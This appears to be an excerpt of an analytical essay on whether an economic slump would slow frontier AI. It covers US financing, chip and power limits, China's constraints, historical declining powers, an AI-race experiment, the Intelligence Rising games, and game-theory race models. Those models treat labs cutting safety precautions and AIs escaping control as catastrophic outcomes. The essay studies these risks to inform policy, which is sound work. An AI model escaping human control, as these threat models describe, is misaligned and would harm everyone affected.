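| Capital | Financial markets, interest rates | Cost of borrowing, investors' confidence |
| Chips | Access to foreign suppliers | Shortage of memory |
| Electricity and buildings | Power grids, builders, local consent | Slow grid connections, opposition to data centres |
| Talent | Universities, visas, high pay | Fewer researchers moving to the United States |

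The American economy is large enough to pay for AI even in a recession, since the planned $828 billion is less than 3% of the country's yearly output. But the companies can no longer pay for everything themselves, so lenders and other investors have to supply the rest. Six large builders of data centres generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, according to figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Moody's expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026 and perhaps more than $1 trillion in 2027.

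Those investors have become more nervous while the economy has been doing well. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Technology shares began to fall soon after a record high on 6 October, and by 25 November the Nasdaq-100 index had briefly dropped 20% below its peak (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026). Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, were yielding almost 18%. A company that borrows $1 billion pays $60 million a year in interest at 6% and $180 million at 18%, which is more than many data centres would earn.

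Strong growth may even have made AI more expensive to finance. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes persistent inflation, the first rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate since 2023, and long-term government borrowing costs at their highest since 2002. A recession would probably lower interest rates, but it would also reduce profits and frighten lenders, so risky companies might not find it easier to borrow.

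The constraint on chips is often physical supply. Moody's finds that buyers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's main type of computer memory, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). American economic growth would not quickly expand their factories. American diplomacy matters more, because it affects whether foreign suppliers keep selling to American firms and refuse to sell to Chinese ones.

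Electricity supply depends more on local conditions. Key4biz reports that a new grid connection can take years in northern Virginia, a data-centre hub, so developers of several American projects plan to generate their own power. Politics may now be a larger obstacle. After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). A rich country can choose to build less even where a poorer one might welcome the construction jobs.

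### AI spending in weak economies

AI spending boomed in the first half of 2025 even though American job growth was weak, housebuilding slumped, and businesses outside AI cut investment. *America's future could hinge on whether AI slightly disappoints* (Smith, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.6% without AI spending, half the actual rate. This supports the view that companies base their AI spending more on AI's prospects than on the national economy.

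The same split appeared in the stronger economy of 2026. In the third quarter, when growth was first estimated at 3.4%, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% while housing investment fell by 3.3%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). AI may have caused some of the weakness elsewhere. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* points to businesses that cannot find construction workers and to falling investment in buildings other than data centres.

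Earlier AI slumps also had little to do with recessions. They came when people lost faith in the technology. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI research, and the British government cut funding for the field. In the United States, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and military funding for AI fell soon afterwards, although the economy was growing.

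Competition from a rising economic power has led governments to spend more on AI. In 1982, when its economy was widely admired, Japan launched a ten-year project to build advanced computers, and the American and British governments responded with large AI programmes of their own. The Japanese project never met its most ambitious goals, but its rivals had already increased their spending.

The recession of 2008 did not prevent the work that led to modern AI either. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto made a breakthrough in image recognition with two graphics cards made for video games, which a university could afford in any economy. When interest rates rose in 2022, technology companies laid off thousands of people, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI soon afterwards. These cases are weaker evidence that AI progress would withstand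 a recession now, because frontier AI has never before cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year or relied so heavily on debt.

### Tariffs and visas

Governments can change the price of these inputs without changing the country's overall strength. In 2025, President Trump put tariffs on a wide range of imports but mostly exempted AI and its supply chain, according to the economic analyst Joey Politano, whom Smith cites. American data centres rely heavily on imported equipment, so the exemption kept their costs lower.

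Tariffs probably mattered less to the pace of AI than to the companies' profits. If imported hardware makes up 60% of a data centre's cost, a 25% tariff would raise the total by 15%, so the same budget would buy 13% less. If the computing power used to train frontier models normally grows fivefold a year, companies would make up that loss in about a month.

The exemption has gaps. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports that a 15% American tariff on polysilicon products such as solar cells was due to start on 4 December 2026. Some data centres use solar power, and their owners bought large quantities of these products before that date.

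Immigration policy affects both construction and research. The National Memo notes that deportations have worsened the shortage of construction workers. In September 2025, the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled foreigners. A leading AI company can easily pay that, but a university or small start-up may not be able to. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply, which suggests that the country is becoming less attractive, although the fee cannot explain a decline that began years earlier.

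Cuts to university research would take longer to affect AI. In its 2026 budget, the administration asked Congress to cut funding for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, by more than half. Congress refused to cut that much. Training a researcher takes five years or more, so even the full cut would have had little effect on the models of 2028. A cut that large could matter a great deal in the 2030s, unless AI systems are doing most of the research by then.

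### How long a slump would delay AI

Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year. If a slump halves training budgets once and growth then resumes at the old rate, developers will reach each new level of computing power about five months later than they otherwise would have (ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years).

A slump that reduces the growth rate causes a longer delay. A hundredfold increase in computing power takes 2.9 years if it grows fivefold a year, but 5.0 years if growth drops to 2.5-fold a year, a delay of 26 months.

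Better algorithms shorten both delays, because developers learn to get the same results from less computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, fivefold annual growth in computing power has the effect of fifteenfold growth. The one-off halving then causes a delay of only three months. The table gives the time needed for a hundredfold increase in computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined.

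| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time without a slump | Time if computing growth falls to 2.5-fold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 26 months |
| Threefold throughout | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| Threefold, falling to twofold in the slump | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | 14 months |

The last case may be the most realistic, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If AI systems do more of this research, progress will depend even more on having chips to run them.

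Companies also keep the chips they already have. Suppose a company has one unit of computing power and plans to buy four more this year. If it halves its purchases, it ends the year with three units instead of five, which is 40% less. The delay is just under four months.

A company can also protect its most important training run. If that run was meant to use 20% of the company's chips and the company ends up with half as many as it planned, it can give the run 40% of them and finish on time. That leaves fewer chips for other experiments and paying customers, and there seem to be few idle chips to make up the shortfall. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that firms renting out chips had customers lined up for years even as analysts lowered their spending forecasts.

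That shortage means a moderate slump might not slow construction. If companies want ten million chips but manufacturers can deliver only seven million, demand can fall by 30% before deliveries drop. Prices would also fall, so the remaining money would buy more.

The Moody's figures give a rough idea of how much a credit crisis could delay AI development. Suppose lenders refused all new credit in 2027 and the six companies could invest only the $644 billion they generated themselves, instead of $1 trillion. If training budgets fell in proportion, the delay would be 3.3 months at fivefold annual growth. If a recession also reduced their cash by a third, the delay would be 6.3 months. UBS describes smaller cuts, which would cause a delay of less than three months even if computing power for training fell by the full 30%.

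These delays would be longer if growth had already slowed, and the companies' own plans suggest that it will. A rise in investment from $800 billion to $1 trillion is only 25%. Even if each dollar bought 40% more computing power than the year before, yearly purchases would grow 1.75-fold, far less than fivefold. Prices may not fall that fast. After falling for decades, computer equipment prices were rising at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo. Developers can keep training budgets growing faster than total purchases by moving chips from other work, but only until they run out of chips to move. At 2.5-fold growth, a one-off halving would cause a delay of nine months, compared with five months at fivefold growth.

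A five-month delay gives safety researchers little extra time, but it is long compared with an American lead of about seven months. If American budgets halved and Chinese developers were unaffected, the lead would shrink to about two months. It would shrink less if Chinese firms depend on copying American models as heavily as ChinaTalk argues.

### Why chips matter more than growth in China

Chinese AI companies raise far less money than American ones, and slower growth probably makes their investors more cautious. The price war among developers also leaves little profit to reinvest. Investors have less reason to fund a company that cannot buy the chips it needs because of American controls. Those controls have tightened over the same years that China's growth has slowed, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage of capital each has caused.

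*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to an Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said access to chips is his company's biggest barrier. The reply accepts the essay's estimate of a tenfold American advantage in computing power and repeats its claim that different export policies could widen that advantage to as much as thirtyfold or narrow it to as little as 1.7-fold.

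If growth is fivefold a year and both sides have equally good algorithms, a thirtyfold advantage gives a lead of about 25 months, a tenfold advantage 17 months and a 1.7-fold advantage four months. The choice of export policy could therefore change the American lead by about 21 months, four times the effect of halving a country's training budgets once. The thirtyfold and 1.7-fold estimates are second-hand and describe extremes, but even half of that range would change the lead more than an ordinary recession would.

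If algorithms also triple in efficiency each year in both countries, a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only ten months. The measured gap is even shorter, probably because of copying and because a chip shortage has forced Chinese developers to focus on efficiency.

State money can replace missing private investment, but it can't easily make up for a shortage of chips. If Beijing doubled every developer's budget while the chip supply stayed the same, developers would mostly bid up chip prices. Some of the money would still help, because developers could pay smugglers more or rent computing power abroad. Over a longer period the government can pay for chip factories, though Huawei's small output suggests that this has worked slowly so far.

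Cheap electricity offsets even less of the cost. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts four years and uses one kilowatt, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $2,800 of electricity over its life. Halving the price of power saves $1,400, about 4% of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. Cheap power helps more with inefficient Chinese chips, because a chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same work costs no more to run if electricity is half the price. China's power stations would matter more if its chip supply improved, because by then American companies may be waiting for grid connections.

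Slower growth has probably influenced what China uses AI for more than how fast its best models improve. Transformer points out that AI+, the government's most detailed AI plan, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The plan's most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and deal with an ageing population, which require AI in factories and hospitals. The government has also not gathered the country's chips into one national project, which a serious attempt to overtake American companies would require.

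This restraint might not last. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* notes that the Communist Party has often moved capital very quickly into whatever it considered strategic, and has often overdone it. A national project would not create new chips, but it could give one developer far more computing power. If ten Chinese companies each had a tenth of the country's computing power, combining it would give a single project ten times as much as any of them had. A weaker Chinese economy could still support such a project, because it would mainly use chips that China already owned.

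### When AI causes the decline

A recession could slow AI, but if investors lost confidence in AI, the resulting bust could also cause a recession. Observers might then wrongly blame the weak national economy for the slowdown in AI.

Smith argues that AI could cause a crash even by slightly disappointing the most optimistic investors, because companies have borrowed on the assumption that those investors are right. He thinks defaults on those loans would do far more damage than falling share prices. Such a disappointment may already have begun. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI has reportedly reserved around $750 billion worth of computing power, equal to fifteen years of revenue at that rate.

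Economists disagree about how much the AI boom contributes to American growth, which makes it hard to say how much a bust would subtract. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Kommersant cites analysts at a Russian firm who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter. The first figure measures investment and the second measures imports. When an American company buys a foreign chip, both rise, and the purchase adds nothing to American output. Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, subtract the imports and find that AI still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied considerably between quarters.

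Imports would cushion a bust, because much of the lost spending would have gone abroad. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) suggests that the fall in imports could nearly offset the direct effect of the fall in spending. The larger danger is that shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. Econbrowser uses a French estimate that consumers spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. A $3 trillion fall in the value of shares would then reduce spending by about $81 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of American consumption, which would slow growth without ending it. Econbrowser warns that a disorderly market could do more harm, as Smith also fears.

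Workers and money would also move to other uses. Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that it is a mistake to subtract data-centre construction from growth as if nothing would replace it. The shortage of builders supports him, because some who now work on data centres would go back to building houses. But builders can change jobs faster than banks can recover from bad loans, so the economy could suffer before it adjusts. The IMF projects that a decline in AI investment could reduce world output by 0.4% by 2028, according to Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). That would be painful but much milder than the crisis of 2008.

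Governments may still protect AI because they fear losing the growth it brings. Yglesias thinks this fear explains why the Trump administration supported the industry so strongly when many voters were worried about electricity prices. Smith likewise sees the tariff exemptions as a sign that Trump considers AI too valuable to damage. If they are right, a government will resist slowing AI most when the rest of the economy is weak, because AI then supplies a larger share of growth. An American slump outside AI could therefore speed up frontier AI development by removing political limits on it.

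The evidence for this motive is indirect, and Trump also opposes a slowdown because he wants to beat China. He still opposed one during the strong growth of 2026, when he had less need for AI to support the economy. Voters can also push for a slowdown, as they did in November.

After a bust, the government might be more willing to regulate AI companies, because it would have less growth to lose and the companies would have less money for lobbying. But executives could argue that China would win the AI race if the United States let their companies fail. If Congress accepted that argument and paid to finish their data centres, the United States might end up with almost as much computing power as it would have had with a stronger economy.

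## Whether powers that fall behind take more risks

If American politicians would rescue failing AI companies because they fear China, they might also take greater risks for the same reason. The theories of preventive war and peaking powers predict that governments losing ground will sometimes gamble. The history of great powers, an experiment with paid volunteers and a series of role-playing games offer some evidence on whether they do.

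The historical evidence is about countries in national decline, while the experiment and the games are about players who are behind in a technological race. A country can be in one position but not the other. The United States, for example, leads in AI but is losing ground to China in output.

### How great powers have responded to decline

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) provides the broadest evidence that declining powers are usually cautious. It compares eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870. A great power counted if it dropped in the ranking of countries by share of world output and stayed down for at least five years, even if its own economy was still growing. Because MacDonald and Parent chose cases by output and not by what happened next, the sample includes declines that ended quietly.

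Retrenchment is a declining state's choice to cut its commitments and spending abroad. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the researchers' own summary of their study for the Belfer Center, counts eleven to fifteen declining states that retrenched, or 61% to 83%. In one to four cases, war broke out close to the change in rank. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and they built up their forces more slowly.

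| Over five years | Declining powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | down 0.8% | up 2.1% (powers not in decline) |
| Military spending | up 2.2% | up 8.4% (powers not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

MacDonald and Parent also found that states that declined faster cut back more and avoided disputes more, whereas Levy and Powell would expect fast declines to be the most dangerous. The two views may be compatible, because shares of world output rarely move quickly enough to make war worthwhile under Powell's rule. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary economic decline but weak evidence about a sudden shift of the kind superintelligence might cause.

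If four of eighteen declines came with a war, most did not, but the rate is still 22%, and a single war between nuclear powers could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

A declining power has less reason to gamble if retrenchment (cutting back its commitments) works. Of eighteen declining powers, fifteen retrenched, and six of those later recovered their rank. None of the other three recovered, but three cases are too few for a strong comparison. If retrenchment made no difference, all six recoveries would still fall among the fifteen by chance about 27% of the time.

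In later work, MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, list four conditions that make cutting back easier:

- capable allies can take over some of the burden
- giving up one commitment does not endanger the others
- defenders have the advantage over attackers
- the state ranks low among the great powers, so it has to react quickly.

Every state with three or four of these conditions retrenched, compared with 44% to 67% of those with fewer. They judge that the United States has three of the four in the Middle East. It probably has fewer in AI, because no ally could take its place at the frontier, and if superintelligence favored attackers, a country that held back would be in danger.

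### What output figures miss

In their 2018 book, MacDonald and Parent narrowed the list to sixteen cases and reached much the same conclusion. According to Defense One (2018), most of these states cut back to avoid bankruptcy, and did so promptly and in proportion to their decline.

The historian Philip Zelikow finds MacDonald and Parent's argument persuasive but objects to how they identify decline. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), he argues that leaders respond to what they believe about their country's prospects, and that rankings of output often don't reflect those beliefs. He would have searched each country's history for times when its leaders seriously debated whether it was in decline. MacDonald and Parent had already defended their measure in an exchange of letters with critics, *Decline and Retrenchment* by Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012). According to Zelikow, they answer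 that output is objective and that no other measure works across so many countries and periods.

The choice of measure matters because the output measure leaves out both of China's crises under Mao Zedong, who responded to the first with aggression and to the second with conciliation. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved during the Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962. In those years, the government completed its break with the Soviet Union and attacked India, and it later sent troops to support North Vietnam. After the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, the government cut back and sought better relations with the United States.

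Zelikow thinks a sample three times as large would still support MacDonald and Parent, because it would contain many more examples of sensible retrenchment. He worries more about what happens when retrenchment succeeds. In 1904 and 1905, Russia lost a war to Japan and suffered a revolution. It then gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and recovered remarkably fast. By 1914 its ministers felt strong enough to stand firm in the Balkans, where they had repeatedly backed down before.

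### The evidence about peaking powers

*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023) argues that over the past 150 years the most dangerous countries have been those whose rapid growth gave way to a long slowdown. In this account, they had gained the means to expand while growing, and the slowdown gave them a reason to do so before their rise ended. Beckley's policy paper *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* adds that such countries became more repressive at home as well as more aggressive abroad.

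Beckley and MacDonald and Parent could both be right, because they studied different kinds of decline. MacDonald and Parent studied states that were overtaken by another country. Beckley studied states whose growth slowed after a long boom, whether or not anyone overtook them. The United States would resemble the first group if China overtook it, while China, whose growth is slowing, already resembles the second. On this reading, history gives more reason to worry about a slowing China than about a declining United States.

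But Beckley's examples cover very different kinds of aggression. As listed by the John Locke Foundation, they include American imperialism in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the Second World War and Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014. The United States fought Spain in 1898, after a severe depression, and Russia attacked a much weaker neighbour. Neither chose to fight an equal. The American case also casts doubt on the idea of a peak, since the United States kept rising for decades afterwards.

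### Germany, Japan and Britain

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are more relevant cases, because both fought other great powers. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, present both as countries whose relative power was about to fade. In an interview with Tufts Now (2022), Beckley says countries in this position often act aggressively to gain power and prestige.

Germany's leaders feared the future. On 7 July 1914, shortly after promising to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg discussed the situation with his aide Kurt Riezler. Riezler's diary, which Zelikow quotes, records that Russia's military power was growing rapidly while Austria was steadily weakening. German generals had similar fears about 1917.

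Zelikow nevertheless denies that Bethmann was planning a preventive war. He thinks Bethmann and the Kaiser were trying, rather thoughtlessly, to support their only dependable ally, and that Russia's new confidence helped turn the crisis into a war. Fear of decline may therefore have made Germany more willing to risk war without being the reason it entered the crisis. The German economy was still growing, and MacDonald and Parent do not count Germany as declining in their sample. The fear was also partly mistaken. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year German generals had expected it to be too strong to defeat, although the war did much to cause the collapse.

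Japan faced a much more definite deadline. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. Its leaders chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to stop it from interfering.

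Japan's 1941 attack on the United States looks like a preventive war caused by a fast and predictable loss of strength, which is how Copeland sees it. It fits the peaking-power thesis less well. Japan's economy struggled in the 1920s but grew quickly in the 1930s, so a slowdown explains its seizure of Manchuria in 1931 better than it explains the 1941 attack. Japan had also been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. The oil embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so it can explain why Japan attacked the United States but not why Japan was expanding.

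Britain is the usual example of a peaceful decline. As the American and German economies overtook its own, Britain gave way to the United States in the western hemisphere, allied with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. It then brought more of its navy home. The United States was easier to accept than most rivals because it was an ocean away and did not threaten Britain itself.

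Britain treated Germany differently, using much of what it saved elsewhere to outbuild the German navy, and it went to war in 1914. Its agreements with France and Russia also made German leaders feel surrounded. A declining power can thus behave sensibly towards most of the world and still compete harder with the rival it fears most, and its prudent agreements with other powers may alarm that rival.

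The United States may be doing something similar. MacDonald and Parent report that it now keeps about a tenth of the troops it once had in the Middle East, and one argument for leaving the region is that it needs the resources to compete with China. So American retrenchment overseas would be poor evidence that the government was ready to slow down in AI.

### Choosing cases by their wars

Germany and Japan are famous cases because they went to war. Historians who start from famous wars and look back for a cause can easily find a fear of decline, since most governments worry about their rivals.

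Suppose that twenty great powers slow down after a long boom, another twenty keep growing, and four in each group start a war. The risk of war is 20% in both groups, so slowing down makes no difference. But someone who studied only the eight wars would leave out the sixteen powers that slowed down and stayed at peace. They would find four wars that began after a slowdown, and could tell a convincing story about how the slowdown led to each one.

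Examples of powers that declined peacefully are easy to find. Japan did not attack anyone after its long boom ended around 1990, though by then it was a democracy under American military protection. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev responded to stagnation by seeking arms control.

The same problem affects estimates of how dangerous rising powers are. The political scientist Graham Allison found that a rising power's challenge to a ruling one ended in war in twelve of sixteen cases. In *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security*, Shifrinson (2018) gives this figure little weight because Allison picked his cases ad hoc. He gives more weight to Copeland's finding that declining states are more likely than rising ones to choose policies that lead to conflict. That finding conflicts with MacDonald and Parent's, although they compared declining states with the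 average great power, not with rising ones.

Hindsight can also distort which powers get labelled "peaking". Agee notes that a peak is much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Germany's power peaked around 1914 and Japan's around 1941, but partly because both countries lost the wars that followed. Had they won, historians might describe them as rising powers. A fair test would use only what leaders could have known before they decided, and would count every slowdown, including forgotten ones.

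### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers set up the race and record everyone's choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 volunteers in 172 pairs. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company that raced against one other player's company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end won a prize worth £2.

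The more often players had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings from the race if they won or tied. For players who always chose it, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

The rules made taking a small risk very attractive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose the unsafe option once against a rival who never did would win by half a step, with less than a 7% chance of ruin. Players chose the unsafe option about 58% of the time.

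Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who took bigger gambles in a separate test were no more likely to choose unsafe development. In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

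This result is fragile. The two full statistical models differ in whether they account for each player's first move. In the model that does, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. The p-value was 0.048, meaning an effect at least that large would appear about 5% of the time by chance if position made no difference. In the other model, the reduction was about 21% and the p-value was 0.113, which most researchers would not treat as a clear effect.

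Both figures apply only when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival had not, the player chose unsafe slightly more often when their lead was longer. Simpler models that ignore these differences also give results in that direction, but they are not statistically significant. Because the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed, one p-value just below 0.05 is weak support for the claim in the paper's title.

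The link with the rival's behaviour was clearer. In the two full models, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were almost twice as high when the rival had just chosen it. In a separate model planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers warn that they cannot separate cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole race so far. Still, the pattern suggests that a government may react more to signs that its rival is cutting corners than to its own place in the race.

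The rules also limit what the experiment can show about catastrophe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win could choose unsafe development, collect the higher payments and risk nothing. That gave losing players a good reason to be reckless, but the reason would not apply if an AI system could escape control and harm everyone. The players were also risking only a few pounds on behalf of imaginary companies, and none had experience leading a country in decline.

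### The Intelligence Rising games

Role-playing games can include governments, armies and disasters that affect everyone. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the researchers ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies from each country. They divide up their AI research and choose other actions, such as spying or signing a treaty. They can keep these actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

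The facilitators list "bad losers" as a recurring pattern. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing an AI system powerful enough to transform society. The losing side was usually a government and its country's companies. For example, China and Tencent might launch a cyberattack on Alphabet. Some conflicts involved conventional forces, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

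The facilitators think the losing side attacked because it feared the winner would impose its values and rule permanently. They came to believe that a prior agreement to leave each other's governments alone was critical to avoiding this. Their explanation closely matches the commitment problem.

Losing teams also had less violent options, such as stealing AI models or research secrets. Such theft was among the most common actions in all the games, and a team with strong hackers could wipe out a rival's lead on the last turn. Taiwan was also a target, and in around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main motive for China's actions towards the island. This led to an invasion to capture its chip factories, which slowed Western companies considerably but did not stop AI progress.

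Teams that were ahead at the end of a close race were reckless too. No team ever delayed releasing its most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

These games are useful for suggesting what could go wrong, but they are weak evidence about how often it would. Players suffer no real harm from starting a nuclear war, and the consequences of breaking a promise end with the game. Most games included people who worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and they may have attacked because they had read that losing states attack. Most players were European or American and may have been poor at predicting how Chinese leaders would act.

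The facilitators point out that they helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory, and they do not give an exact number of attacks. Still, the games show that informed people trying to win often saw an attack as reasonable.

### When a country is both declining and behind

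The preventive motive depends on where a country expects to be later, so neither the experiment, which recorded only who was ahead at the time, nor most of the games test it directly. The end of an Intelligence Rising game is a closer test, because the losing side expects to lose everything at once, but the evidence from that stage is also the least reliable.

If the American economy went into decline, the United States would probably stay ahead in AI for some time. MacDonald and Parent's findings suggest that it would save money by cutting commitments abroad, and Britain's example suggests that it might spend the savings on competing with China. AI could look especially attractive to a declining power that still leads, because it might restore the country's strength with less political damage than a war.

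A deep slump would leave China both weaker as a nation and behind in AI, and the closest parallel among these cases is Japan in 1941. American chip controls, like the American oil embargo on Japan, deny a rival something it cannot easily replace. But the embargo would have immobilised the Japanese navy within a few years, whereas chip controls mainly slow China's future progress. China also has much safer options than war, since it can make some chips, smuggle others and copy American models.

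Those alternatives would look less adequate if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to build superintelligence. Chips might then seem as urgent to them as oil did to Japan. China's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence, which suggests that its leaders did not see AI that way when they wrote it.

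## Whether a lead is spent on safety

Supporters of an American lead expect the United States to use some of it to proceed more cautiously. Game theorists have worked out when a self-interested leader would do that. AI companies' pauses in 2026 provide a first real case to compare with those results.

### The race model

Much later work draws on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is its speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

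A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility to that rival. Losing the race is as bad as a disaster to the team when e is 1, and the team does not mind who wins when e is 0.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The level cannot go above 1.

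The formula follows from the runner-up's choices. If hostility is 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just under 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the runner-up would cut its precautions and win. If the leader chose 0.2 instead, winning and losing would both be worth 0.1 to the runner-up, so it would have no reason to cut further. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is therefore 0.2.

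In this model, a lead of 1 equals the delay that complete precautions would cause. If that delay were twelve months, the risks would be as follows.

| Lead | Risk of disaster, hostility 1 | Risk of disaster, hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% |
| 7 months | 42% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

Between bitter enemies, an economic decline that cut the American lead from seven months to four would raise the risk from 42% to 67%. A diplomatic decline could do as much harm without changing the lead. If China came to expect worse treatment from a victorious United States, and hostility rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk with a seven-month lead would rise from zero to 42%. Chinese decline would lengthen the American lead and make the race safer.

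The model assumes, however, that a team gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to or by winning with a wider margin, so the leader spends its whole lead on safety. Real companies earn money by releasing products sooner, and a government may want as large a margin as it can get. The formula therefore shows how much safety a lead makes possible, but a real leader may choose less.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They modeled two bitterly hostile teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the capability a team gives up by being completely safe. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams and full information, the risk rises to 67%. A team that knows a rival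 is close has a reason to take risks. A government that wrongly believed its rival was close would presumably take more risks too, so exaggerated reports of Chinese progress could make American developers less careful.

Hostility can also fall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every competitor to give away part of the winnings. If each pledges half, and considers giving that money to good causes only 20% as bad as a disaster, effective hostility falls from 1 to about 0.56, and a seven-month lead is enough for complete safety.

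A promise between countries to share the benefits of AI could reduce hostility in the same way, but it has the same commitment problem as Aschenbrenner's plan. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that even a company might become powerful enough to break its pledge.

### Adding national output to the lead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two countries that could build superintelligence. Each country either pauses, which means taking every precaution, or races. Someone still wins if both pause, but safely. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. The model has four main quantities:

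- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research progress and national output combined.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if coming second is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.
- Uncertainty is doubt about whether, and with how much capability, anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a given gap affects who wins.

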